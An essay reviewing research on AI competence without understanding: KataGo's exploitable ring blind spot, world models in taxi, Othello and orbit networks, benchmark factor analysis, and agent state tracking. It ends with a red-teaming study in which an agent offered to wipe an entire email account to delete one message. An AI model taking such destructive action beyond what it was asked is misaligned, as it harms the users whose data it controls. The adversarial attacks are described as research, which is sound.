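Natural selection is an optimiser in the broad sense, because it reliably produces organisms that are good at surviving and reproducing. It produced eyes without a model of what an eye is for. A patch of light-sensitive cells helps an animal detect shadows, a patch in a shallow pit also gives a rough sense of direction, and a deeper pit with a lens forms an image. Each change spread because it helped the animals that had it at the time. Selection doesn't favour a worse eye now because it could lead to a better one later.

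Dennett called this *competence without comprehension*, and in an essay that the blogger Durusau quotes, he credits Alan Turing with the same discovery. Before electronic computers, "computers" were people who had to understand mathematics to do their jobs. Turing realised that one could break their work into mechanical steps that require no understanding, like those a machine follows to do long multiplication.

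In 2019 Maxime Derex and three colleagues tested whether human technology can also improve in this way. They used a wheel that rolled down a sloping track one metre long. Each of its four spokes held a weight that could sit in any of twelve positions, so there were 12⁴ = 20,736 possible arrangements. A wheel rolls faster if its weights are close to the hub, and an uneven arrangement can also help by giving it a better start. The participants formed 14 chains of five people. Each person had five attempts to make the wheel faster, then passed their last two arrangements and the speeds to the next person in the chain. After their attempts, participants predicted which wheel would win in each of ten pairs.

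| | First person in chain | Fifth person in chain |
|---|---|---|
| Average speed on last attempt (metres per hour) | 123.6 | 145.7 |
| Average score on the test of understanding (out of 10) | 4.60 | 4.47 |

The highest possible speed was about 154 metres per hour, so the chains achieved roughly 70 per cent of the available improvement without any gain in understanding by this measure.

In another 14 chains, participants could also pass on a written theory. The wheels improved at about the same rate. Most theories were wrong or covered only one of the two principles. People who inherited a theory about one principle mostly built wheels that fitted it. They did better on questions about that principle and worse on questions about the other. An incomplete theory thus narrowed what people tried, a problem that blind copying avoids.

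Other researchers dispute the result about understanding. *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, an account of a partial replication in Lyon, points out that the original test offered "no difference" as a third answer to every question, although it was never correct. Participants who assumed that all three answers were equally common would have lost about a third of their marks. Using new tests without this option, the Lyon researchers found that understanding rose along with speed.

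Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment with 90 people in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*. Scores on a version of the original test had no relation to wheel speed, but the quality of participants' written theories rose over the first four generations, and better theories went with faster wheels. They think the original test was flawed because people practised building wheels and then had to compare pictures of them. They have a good point, but their correlation doesn't show that better theories caused the faster wheels, because somebody who inherits a fast wheel with its weights near the hub can infer half the theory from it.

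The changes were not random either. The cognitive scientist Olivier Morin, in Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*, noted that participants avoided arrangements that made both acceleration and speed worse. The experiment therefore supports the conclusion that a design can improve faster than its makers' understanding of it, but not that selection alone produced the improvement. *Cultural evolution*, a commentary on a field study of bow-making among the Hadza, a foraging people, likewise concludes that sophisticated technology can evolve without complete causal understanding. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, a review of such experiments, says that people need only copy the successful solutions selectively.

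Copying is less useful when conditions change. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* argues that someone who copies a technique without understanding it may succeed while the situation stays the same, but that adapting the technique, if the usual materials run out, will often require knowing why it worked. For example, a good start would matter more on a much shorter track. Someone who understood the wheel could move the weights accordingly, while a chain of copiers would need a new series of attempts. Selection can therefore handle new situations, but only after many variants have been tried in them and most of the failures have been eliminated.

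### Selection against an opponent

Evolution has a serious handicap in a conflict because it is slow and responds only to differences that have already affected survival. It can't hide an advantage until the right moment or prepare for a countermeasure that nobody has used yet. Bacteria evolve resistance to drugs without planning, but only through enormous numbers of deaths, and people can look for another drug in the meantime. A system that tried to take power by trial and error would need to survive its early failures, and people who noticed them would try to stop it.

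The usual reply is that selection can produce something that plans, even if selection itself doesn't. Evolution produced human brains, which can anticipate an enemy's next move in seconds. A participant in the discussion of Wentworth's problem gives an artificial example in which a central computer sends out simple robots every day, keeps the ones that collected the most of some resource, and makes more like them. Nothing in this system plans, and it improves slowly. To speed it up, the computer could use video from the robots to train a predictor of how well any set of robot rules will work, then search for the rules with the best predicted results. The system would then have a world model and a planning process because they save time.

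If the reply is right, selection can produce a capable planner without anyone understanding how it works, but it does not let a powerful system do without a model. Claim (a) still holds for systems that have to outwit people, even if the process that produced them involved no understanding. The planner's model could still be quite wrong in places, because selection removes an error only if that error made the planner's predecessors do worse in situations they actually met.

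## Go programs and orbit predictors: strong performance with a faulty model

The Go program KataGo became much better than any human by playing against itself, but it did not learn from those games how to judge one type of position that amateurs can handle.

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. A player who loses a large group usually loses the game.

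### How KataGo chooses a move

KataGo's neural network takes a position, assigns a probability to each possible next move, and estimates the chance of winning. The program then searches ahead by following promising moves and replies until it reaches a position it hasn't examined. The network evaluates that position, and the program uses the result to update its estimates for the moves that led there. Each pass through this process is a *visit*, and more visits per move generally mean stronger play. During training, KataGo plays itself and adjusts the network so that the move probabilities match the moves the search favored and the win estimates match the results of the games.

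KataGo is given the exact rules of Go, whereas MuZero had to learn its own model of each game. KataGo can therefore always compute the exact result of a move, including which stones it captures. When it misjudges a position, the error comes from the network's evaluation or the limited depth of its search.

### The circular trap

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave et al., 2023) describes a second program, the adversary, trained only to beat KataGo. The adversary played repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned from its own moves. It could run KataGo's network on any position to predict KataGo's replies, but it couldn't inspect the network's weights.

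The first adversary won by tricking KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. After Wang and colleagues blocked this trick with a hand-written rule, their next adversary found something more interesting. It lures KataGo into building a large ring of connected stones around a small enemy group, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. They tested this adversary against the strongest KataGo network of the time, without the hand-written rule:

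| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| none (network alone) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

With 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on a high-end home computer. The win rate at ten million visits comes from only 50 games, so it could be off by about 12 percentage points either way, but KataGo was clearly still losing more often than it won.

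The adversary is a poor Go player and loses to human amateurs. Training it took about 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it learned only how to exploit KataGo.

The trick is simple enough for a person to use. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server more than 90 per cent of the time, without help from a computer. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine stones, a head start that would almost guarantee a human professional the win. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the research team's website, cyclic attacks also work against the programs ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai, Golaxy and FineArt.

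KataGo typically put its chance of winning above 99 per cent for most of a game, and the estimate often collapsed only one move before KataGo lost the ring. To find the cause, Wang and colleagues compared the network's activity on two positions that differed by a single stone, which either closed the ring or left it open. The activity was similar up to layer 25, but a few channels in layer 26 differed sharply. Those channels also changed when KataGo's developers trained it to resist the attack. These findings suggest where the misjudgement arises, but they don't show what the channels compute.

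### Why deeper search does not repair a wrong evaluation

A search that averages many evaluations removes some errors but not others. Let v be the true value of a position, b an error that all the evaluations share, and eᵢ the random error in evaluation i. The average of N evaluations is

v + b + (e₁ + e₂ + … + e_N)/N.

If the random errors are independent and typically about 0.2, averaging 10,000 evaluations reduces them to about 0.002, but it does not change the shared error b. Suppose KataGo's true chance of winning is 5 per cent, but its network estimates about 95 per cent for every position in which the ring is still on the board. The average stays near 95 per cent however many of those positions the search examines. KataGo's errors about rings are all in the same direction, so they do not cancel out as MuZero's errors in Go largely did.

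The search can correct the network's misjudgment only by following a line of play until the ring is captured and its stones are removed under the rules. If the capture is 20 moves away and each player has three plausible moves per turn, there are 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, lines to consider. Ten million visits would cover less than 0.3 per cent of them. KataGo concentrates its visits on certain lines, but the network that misjudges the ring also determines where most of those visits go. In the online discussion of *Beyond the Board*, a summary of later work on these attacks, one commenter suggests that the network rates the crucial moves so low that the search hardly ever tries them.

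Increasing KataGo's search about 2,400-fold, measured in visits, reduced the adversary's win rate from 97 to 72 per cent. But that is a huge amount of extra computation to avoid a mistake that a beginner can learn to avoid from a short explanation.

### Attempts to remove the weakness

KataGo's developers started adding circular positions to its training games in December 2022. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after further training it won 47 per cent of games against the improved network at 4,096 visits.

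*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested three defences. One was the developers' programme of added positions, which had continued. In another, an attacker looked for new tricks over nine rounds, and KataGo trained against each one. The table gives the win rates of new attackers against these two defences.

| Defence | Attack | KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's wins |
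|---|---|---|---|
| Added positions, December 2023 network | ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Added positions, December 2023 network | "gift" | 512 | 91% |
| Added positions, May 2024 network | larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | small group inside ring | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | elongated ring | 512 | 81% |

The rows involve different attackers and networks, so they don't show how search affects any one attack. *Beyond the Board* reports that the attacker with the 65 per cent win rate won only 27 per cent of games when the same network had 65,536 visits. In the "gift" attack, KataGo pointlessly gives away two stones, and the rule against repeating a position then stops it from recapturing.

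The remaining defence was to use a different type of network. Most Go programs use convolutional networks, which process small neighbourhoods of the board and combine the results, and this might have made a large ring hard to recognise. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program with a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, which can relate distant points directly. The program reached a professional level but could still be beaten with the ring. The researchers now suspect that self-play causes the weakness, because a program that plays only copies of itself may never face an opponent that exploits its mistakes.

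KataGo learned to resist the attacks it trained on. But to a human, the new rings look much like the old ones and are no harder to defend against. KataGo seems to have learned about particular rings without learning the general fact that a ring, like any other group, needs room to survive.

In the summer of 2026, KataGo's developers released transformer networks of their own. *Transformers are here*, by AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, reports that these networks misread complicated fights less often. This is a general assessment, not a test against ring attacks, and Tseng and colleagues' result is a reason not to assume that transformers solve the problem.

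KataGo can also lose in ordinary play if the conditions favour the human enough. In July 2026 it lost a three-game match to Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, who lost the first game heavily but won the next two, Kang (2026) reported in the Korean newspaper Electronic Times. According to the Guangzhou newspaper Yangcheng Evening News (2026), Shin had a two-stone head start, worth about 17 points, and won the second game by carefully protecting this lead. KataGo had 20 seconds per move. The match is some evidence of KataGo's strength in normal positions, but little evidence of whether it still has the blind spot.

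KataGo's record weakens premise 3 of the reassuring argument, which assumes that a badly confused system would be confused about many things and would therefore stay weak. KataGo was superhuman, and people had used and studied it for years before anyone exploited its error about ring-shaped groups of stones. This shows that a system can be very skilled and still make a gross error, but not that the error could be about its goal, because KataGo has an exact goal and makes no error about it.

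The case also gives some support to critics of the disaster scenarios, because a machine in conflict with people might lose if they knew about a blind spot and exploited it. But Wang and colleagues found KataGo's weakness by practising against a frozen copy with a great deal of computing power. People would need similar access to a dangerous system before the conflict began.

### Taxi routes and detours

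KataGo had a perfect transition function from the start. A system that learns only from examples also has to discover how its world works, and it may perform well without learning much about this.

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) used records of New York taxi rides to build a data set of routes through Manhattan, each with a starting point, a destination and a list of directions such as "north, east, east". They trained transformers to predict the next direction without showing them a map. The best transformer found the shortest route for 97 per cent of new pairs of places. A simple function could also read the taxi's current intersection from the network's internal activity over 90 per cent of the time. The network therefore appeared to have a world model in the modest sense of a representation of the current state.

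Vafa and colleagues argue that legal next moves are weak evidence that a program has an accurate model of the game. In a version of Connect 4 with seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, where players continue until the board is full, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions. It has no information about the board, but its moves are almost always legal because columns are rarely full. A proper test has to cover longer sequences of moves.

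Vafa and colleagues therefore proposed two tests. The first checks whether the network allows the same continuations after two routes that lead to the same intersection and have the same destination. The second checks whether, when two routes lead to different places, the network can identify the continuations that are legal from only one of them. A perfect map scores 1 on both tests. They also simulated detours by occasionally replacing the network's chosen direction with another legal one, so that it had to find a route from the new position.

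| Training routes | Same-place test | Different-places test | Trips completed: no detours | 1% chance of detour per turn | 10% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest routes with simulated traffic | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random wandering | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% |

The routes in the first training set average about 40 steps, so a 1 per cent chance of a detour at each step affects about a third of trips. The first network lost close to that share, so a single detour was apparently enough to ruin most of the trips that had one.

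When Vafa and colleagues reconstructed the street map implied by the networks' directions, it included streets that ran the wrong way and flyovers that don't exist. This happened even for the network trained on random wandering. Occasional mistakes alone don't explain the distortion, because when the researchers added errors to correct routes at the networks' error rate, the resulting map stayed much closer to the real one.

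These results are consistent with Richens and colleagues' theorem, although a network that can reach any address seems to have many goals. The theorem requires success at long sequences of sub-goals, and the networks trained on shortest routes couldn't recover after being sent down the wrong street.

Random wandering takes a taxi to places and along approaches that a sensible driver would avoid, and the network trained on it coped far better with detours. That network was also much larger than the first and had about 30 times as many training routes. The network trained on simulated traffic was just as large and had ten times as many routes as the first, but it did no better. The variety of routes therefore seems to have mattered more than their number.

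### The board inside an Othello network

Othello provides the best-known evidence that a network can form a model of something it is never shown. Players place discs on a board, and each move turns over any opposing discs trapped in a line between the new disc and another of the same colour. A move is legal only if it turns over at least one disc. To predict legal moves from a list of earlier moves, one has to keep track of the discs' colours, which the list doesn't record.

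Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small transformer on such lists in *Emergent World Representations* (2022). They could read the board from the network's internal activity with a probe, but the network might not have been using that information. To test this, they changed the activity so that the probe read one disc as the other colour. The network then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board, including some that were illegal on the real one, which showed that the internal board helped determine its predictions.

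Later work found that the network stored the board more simply than researchers had first thought. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg describe each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" instead of black, white or empty. This let them change the network's internal board by adding a single list of numbers to its activity at each layer. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that an equally simple probe can read the board even from a network with one layer.

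Vafa, Chen and colleagues applied their own tests to two Othello networks, one trained on synthetic games and the other on championship games. Both did well on the older tests, but only the network trained on synthetic games reliably treated move orders that led to the same board as equivalent. When the researchers forced unusual moves on the networks, that network still played almost entirely legal games, while the other failed at once. Champions avoid bad moves, so their games cover only a small part of what can happen on the board, and the taxi routes were limited in the same way.

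### Accurate orbits and nonsensical forces

A network might represent the state of its world and still not use that representation when it learns something new. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test for this, the *inductive bias probe*, which measures how a trained network generalises from a few examples of a new task.

It is easiest to explain with a corridor of five cells, which they used as one of their cases. The network reads a list of moves that start in cell 1, and has learned to predict legal next moves. The researchers then give each cell a random label, 0 or 1, and train the network briefly on 100 examples of move lists with the right labels. "Right, right" and "right, left, right, right" both end in cell 3. A network that generalises from the robot's position will give both lists the same label, even if it has seen only one of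 them. After repeating this with many random labellings, the researchers calculate

R = P(same prediction | the two lists end in the same cell)

D = P(different predictions | the two lists end in different cells),

and rescale both so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. R is low if the network separates lists that belong together, and D is low if it merges lists that it should keep apart. The transformer's predicted next moves were always legal, yet it scored only 0.48 on R and 0.68 on D. An older type of network that reads moves one at a time scored 0.78 and 0.92, so the results depend partly on the design.

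In their main experiment, they trained a transformer on ten million simulated solar systems to predict each planet's next position. Its errors accounted for less than 0.01 per cent of the variation in position. Even 100 steps ahead, its squared error was about 1,000 times smaller than that of a rule that assumes the planet stays put.

Newton's law of gravitation says that the force between a planet and its sun is

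F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues trained the network further on a small number of true forces and asked it for the rest. Its answers were poor. They then ran a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers, and applied it to the network's predictions for five groups of solar systems. It found a different formula each time. In one, the force depended only on the cosine of the cosine of a mass and not on distance at all. When they gave a very simple learning method the true masses, positions and velocities instead, the same search found Newton's law in all five groups.

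A planet's mass cancels out of its equation of motion, so nobody could infer it from the orbit. To make the task fair, the researchers gave the network two of the true forces from each solar system in the test. The masses don't change within a system, so the network only had to work out how force varies with distance.

Experiments with Othello suggest what the network had learned instead. When Vafa and colleagues trained networks to output the whole board, the boards they produced were often wrong in places but still implied the right set of legal moves. The networks also tended to treat two different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. They had recovered enough of the board for their training task, but did not represent the rest accurately. They resemble the value-equivalent models that Grimm and colleagues describe, which need to be right only about whatever affects the calculations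 they are used for.

The earlier training still helped. The Othello transformer learned to identify which colour had more discs with 96 per cent accuracy, compared with 75 per cent for the same network without training on moves. The transformer already had some of the information about the board and could use it once it had enough examples.

### An ellipse or a force

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the failure over gravity to assumptions built into the orbit network and made three changes.

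Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and each bin started with its own random list of numbers. At first, the lists for two neighbouring positions were therefore no more alike than the lists for two positions on opposite sides of the sun. Training only partly repaired this. Liu and colleagues examined the trained network and found that it represented a circular orbit as four fuzzy clouds. A network with such a poor map can't accurately calculate distances, which it needs to calculate forces. Liu and colleagues used ordinary continuous coordinates instead.

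Small errors in continuous predictions accumulate, however, until the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies off into space. They therefore added random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to recover from slightly wrong inputs. With the right amount of noise, its forecasts were more accurate than those of networks that used bins.

Forces still didn't emerge clearly. The network could see up to 100 past positions, and it seemed to be fitting an ellipse to them and continuing the curve, much as Kepler described orbits before Newton explained them. The length and width of the ellipse could be read almost perfectly from its internal activity. The last change was to let the network see only the two most recent positions. These are enough for Newton's method, because over a short time step Δt the next position is approximately

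r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) − GM Δt² r(t)/|r(t)|³.

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line. The last, in which M is the sun's mass, bends the path towards the sun. When the network saw only two positions, which are too few to determine an ellipse, it represented the force almost perfectly (R² ≈ 0.999, where 1 is perfect), compared with about 0.9 when it saw 100.

The network that fitted ellipses made better forecasts because using many past positions made it less sensitive to noise. Training for accurate prediction alone would therefore favour Kepler's description over Newton's. A system can predict very well by summarising the usual pattern, but that summary may be useless for working out, for example, how the orbit would change if the sun were heavier.

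Liu and colleagues show that transformers can represent forces, so the earlier failure doesn't reveal a general limit of transformers. But their setting was simpler, because the sun's mass was the same in every system and the network never had to learn how force depends on it. They also tested whether a probe could find the force inside the network, whereas Vafa and colleagues tested whether the network would use it to generalise. And they limited the window to two positions because they already knew the form of Newton's law, while someone studying an unfamiliar subject would not know which restriction to impose.

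### Human blind spots and narrow training

A defender of KataGo could argue that its mistakes with ring-shaped groups of stones are blind spots like those people have. Optical illusions fool people, and chess masters sometimes overlook simple mates, but we don't conclude from this that people don't understand what they see or play.

The objection is partly right. If someone could play a million games against a frozen copy of a human champion, they might find tricks that work every time. But KataGo differs in how badly it generalised from correction. A novice who hears about the ring can watch for rings of any size, while KataGo trained on large numbers of examples and still lost to slightly different ones. The objection also doesn't help the reassuring argument, because if people can be highly competent and badly wrong about something too, competence is even weaker evidence that a system's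 model is accurate throughout.

The objection that all these systems had very narrow training is harder to answer. KataGo was trained only on Go, and the taxi networks only on lists of directions. A person who had only ever read lists of directions might not have a good map of Manhattan either. The experiments suggest that breadth helps, since random routes and synthetic games produced much better world models than expert routes and championship games. A system trained on text about physics, cities and games might connect facts that a narrow system cannot.

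Vafa, Chang and colleagues tried a small version of the force task on o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three language models from 2025. They gave each model 450 positions of a planet in each of five solar systems, along with ten of the true force values, and asked for the others. Most of the answers were poor, although all three models could have stated Newton's law if asked. However, the instructions didn't mention that the numbers were forces, so the task tested whether the models would apply the law of gravity unprompted. Much stronger models have also replaced all three since then.

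## Whether different abilities rise together in current AI models

KataGo and the taxi networks had very narrow training, so their blind spots may be a poor guide to models trained on text, pictures and code about nearly everything. If these broader models gain common sense as they become more powerful, a model that gets better at mathematics should usually get better at everyday judgement too. Researchers can partly test this by comparing models' scores on *benchmarks*, which are standard sets of questions or tasks.

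### One factor and a remainder

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He proposed that a single factor, general intelligence or *g*, explains this. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) looks for a similar factor in language models, treating each model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a test.

Let z_ij be model i's score on benchmark j, rescaled so that every benchmark has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. *Principal component analysis* finds the weights v_j, whose squares add up to 1, that make the weighted total

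G_i = Σ_j v_j z_ij

vary as much as possible between models. Each score then splits into two parts,

z_ij = v_j G_i + e_ij,

where v_j G_i is the score that the general factor predicts and e_ij is the remainder. If every pair of K benchmarks has the same correlation r, and r is not negative, the general factor explains a share

(1 + (K − 1)r) / K

of the total variation. With five benchmarks, this is 20 per cent if r is 0, 60 per cent if r is 0.5 and 92 per cent if r is 0.9. A share of 20 per cent on five benchmarks would therefore mean that they had nothing in common. The same correlation also gives a smaller share when there are more benchmarks, so we can't directly compare percentages from different collections.

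The general factor typically explains 40 to 60 per cent of the variation in people's test scores. The figure is usually higher for language models. Krakauer found 90 per cent for 19 models on five benchmarks covering general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) reports 65.6 per cent for 591 models on 12 tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75 per cent for 156 models on ten benchmarks, and concludes that many benchmarks measure much the same thing.

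Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has a larger collection of 39 benchmarks. Its *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that the general factor explains about half the variation in scores on the more recent benchmarks. A much smaller component, only borderline significant, is associated with good scores on tasks like operating a computer and poor scores on vision and very hard mathematics. The title calls this component "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude.

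Burnell and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, found three factors rather than a single one in a sample of 29 models. The factors were comprehension, language modelling and reasoning, and they were still related, with a correlation of 0.51 between comprehension and reasoning. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes disagreements about the number of factors mainly to changes in the models that researchers test and to overly narrow collections of benchmarks.

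Krakauer argues that the general factor is weakening as models specialise. On four benchmarks, its share of the variance in scores fell from 92 per cent for models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64 per cent for those released after September 2024. But the later group contains only four models, and random scores for four models on four benchmarks would typically give a share of about 60 per cent. The 64 per cent figure is therefore compatible with a general factor, several factors or none. Krakauer accepts that the data are too few to confirm a second factor.

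The remainders give better evidence of specialisation. After Krakauer removed the general factor, competition mathematics still correlated positively with graduate science, and school arithmetic with programming. Most of the other correlations became negative, and the average across all pairs was −0.24, but much of that follows from how the remainders are calculated. When the weights are nearly equal, each model's five remainders must roughly cancel out, so their average correlation would be about −0.25 even if no ability came at the expense of another.

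### What a common factor does not prove

Later models are better than earlier ones at almost everything, so a sample that covers several years will show strong correlations whatever their cause. When Krakauer subtracted a straight-line trend for release date from each benchmark, the general factor's share fell from 90 to 77 per cent. This suggests the date explains only part of the pattern. In an analysis of 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 overall and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories, such as mathematics and coding. It warns that differences in release date and computing power inflate such correlations.

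Much of the remaining correlation could arise because developers work on many abilities at once. If one team improves a model's chess and another improves its French, the teams may share no methods or data, but each might raise its score by ten points a year. Across the yearly versions, chess and French scores would then have a correlation of 1, and the general factor would explain all the variation, even though no single ability underlies both. Rival developers with different budgets would produce the same pattern across models released in a single year.

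Epoch AI calls this possibility the "contingent" world and contrasts it with a "deep" world, in which one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated. Benchmark scores look about the same in both. Epoch AI takes Claude as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's work on coding agents had not also made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. A benchmark of something absent from the models' training would be a better test, but outsiders don't know what the training included.

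The difference matters for the singularity paradox because a developer who made a model powerful would get common sense as a by-product in the deep world, but would have to train it separately in the contingent world. Companies that sell general assistants have good commercial reasons to do that training, but a group that wanted only a planner for, say, military logistics might not.

A correlation also does not measure how high the scores are. If every model scored exactly 30 points lower on vision than on mathematics, the correlation between the two would still be perfect. Models can therefore have very uneven abilities even when there is a strong general factor.

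### Research physics and coffee mugs

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished problems from specialists across theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less, and most physicists could attempt only a few of the 50. One is to find the size of the disturbances that develop in a fluid as it flows over a flat plate. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with web access and the ability to run programs, got 49 right at an average cost of under three dollars per problem. The physicists had at first marked several more answers wrong, but found that the errors were in their own solutions. Without web access, GPT-6 Astra got 46 right.

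The problem it missed gave a curve and asked for an equation that produces it, and the intended solution relied partly on a play on words. All 50 problems had definite answers that a physicist could reach by adapting known techniques. Chandra and colleagues think current agents are much weaker at choosing interesting questions and at switching to a simpler related problem when the original is too hard. They base this on their own experience and have no measurements.

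At the other extreme, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that ought to be easy for people. One shows coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four variants on the same task. The five best models were right 96 to 98 per cent of the time on a single try. On average, they answered all four variants correctly four times each, 16 answers in all, in 86 per cent of the groups.

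Part of this drop comes from using a stricter standard. GPT-6 Astra was right 96.8 per cent of the time on one try. If its errors were independent, it would get all 16 answers right only about 59 per cent of the time (0.968¹⁶), but it did so 83.4 per cent of the time. Its errors must therefore be concentrated on particular questions. Across all 18 models, Kelly and colleagues attribute about half the shortfall to questions a model always got wrong and half to questions it got wrong only sometimes.

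Four people answered the original question in each group without a calculator or other aids, and Kelly and colleagues discarded any question that fewer than three of the four got right. On the remaining questions, individual people were right 90.8 per cent of the time. The best models therefore did better than a typical person on a single try, although the writers had kept only questions that at least one earlier model got wrong. Nobody asked the participants to answer 16 times, so we don't know how consistent they would have been.

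Among the broad categories, people did worst on mathematics and symbol manipulation and best on vision, while models did the reverse. Visual perception errors, mostly misjudged positions or paths and miscounted objects, accounted for 73 per cent of the models' wrong answers. More reasoning did little to reduce these errors. When Google's Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned at high instead of low effort, its score for getting all 16 answers right rose by 42 points in mathematics and symbol manipulation but by only 3 in vision. Similarly, deeper search did little to correct KataGo's misjudgement of rings.

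Newer models have nevertheless closed much of the gap. The table gives the share of groups in which each model got all 16 answers right.

| Model | All questions | Mathematics and symbols | Vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 83.4% | 92.5% | 73.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 92.4% | 98.3% | 90.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 49.7% | 70.8% | 30.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 73.7% | 83.3% | 62.4% |

OpenAI released the two Astra models only about two months apart. Vision improved more than mathematics in both families, although the Astra models had less room to improve in mathematics.

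Even within vision, models' abilities are uneven. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, reveals consistent weaknesses in models. But GPT-6 Astra did better than people on *FlowBench* (2026), which tests judgements about the arrangement of objects. On questions about relations, such as which object is closer, it scored 94 per cent and people scored 87 per cent. On harder questions, such as how many objects lie within a certain distance, it scored 86 per cent and people scored 71 per cent. The comparison is rough because people and models answered different subsets of the questions.

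### Unfamiliar games

The fastest change was on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games without instructions. An agent has to explore each game, infer its rules and goal, and then plan. This is close to what critics mean when they say a capable system must understand its world.

When the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50 per cent, according to *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (Buntz, 2026). ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that two models from the spring, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, scored 0.43 and 0.18 per cent. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the standard setup.

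ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model built compact symbolic world models of unfamiliar games, writing their mechanics as logical rules in its own shorthand. It needed fewer actions than the median human on 96 per cent of levels. Richens and colleagues' theorem would lead us to expect a world model in an agent that reaches many goals, although here the model wrote its rules down, so nobody had to extract them from its choices.

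GPT-6 Astra's score also depended heavily on memory. On the standard setup, it could carry forward only the notes it saved. With an adapter that preserved its hidden reasoning between steps, it scored 99.9 per cent. Its remaining failures on the standard setup were therefore due more to losing information during the game than to an inability to work out the rules.

### Losing track of the surroundings

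An agent can have the right rules and still fail if it is wrong about the current state. A corridor robot that thinks it is in cell 2 when it is in cell 1 will make a sensible plan for the wrong cell. Song and Cai (2026) tested how often this causes language agents to fail in *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*. In one of their three simulated environments, an agent moves objects between rooms and containers, working through sub-goals in order. After each action it updates a written record of where everything is, and the researchers compare the record with the true state.

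Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded in every run when it had 5 things to track and in none when it had 20 or more. Song and Cai looked at failed runs near the point of collapse, across all three environments and two models. In 71 to 78 per cent of these runs, the record had become mostly wrong before the agent attempted an impossible action, typically two steps earlier. The agents were mostly choosing actions that suited an outdated state of the world. The impossible action came first in at most 3 per cent of these runs.

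Small errors over many steps can produce a steep drop in success. If each of 40 steps must go right, an agent that is 99 per cent reliable per step finishes 67 per cent of its runs, and one that is 95 per cent reliable finishes 13 per cent. Song and Cai are therefore unconvincing when they compare the collapse to water boiling and argue that a gradual build-up of errors would produce a smoother decline. GPT-4o collapsed at about 16 items and its smaller version, GPT-4o mini, at about 19, which doesn't fit their conclusion that stronger models collapse later. All their models were small or old by late 2026, so the exact limits are out of date. The order of events is more informative, since it suggests that better memory might help these agents more than better planning.

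In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave language-model agents real email accounts, file storage and the ability to run commands, and invited twenty researchers to try to make them fail. One researcher told an agent called Ash, running on Kimi K2.5, a fictional password and later asked it to delete the email containing it. Ash had no tool for deleting a single email. When the researcher kept pressing, Ash offered to reset the whole email account, which it called a "nuclear" option, and asked for confirmation before going ahead.

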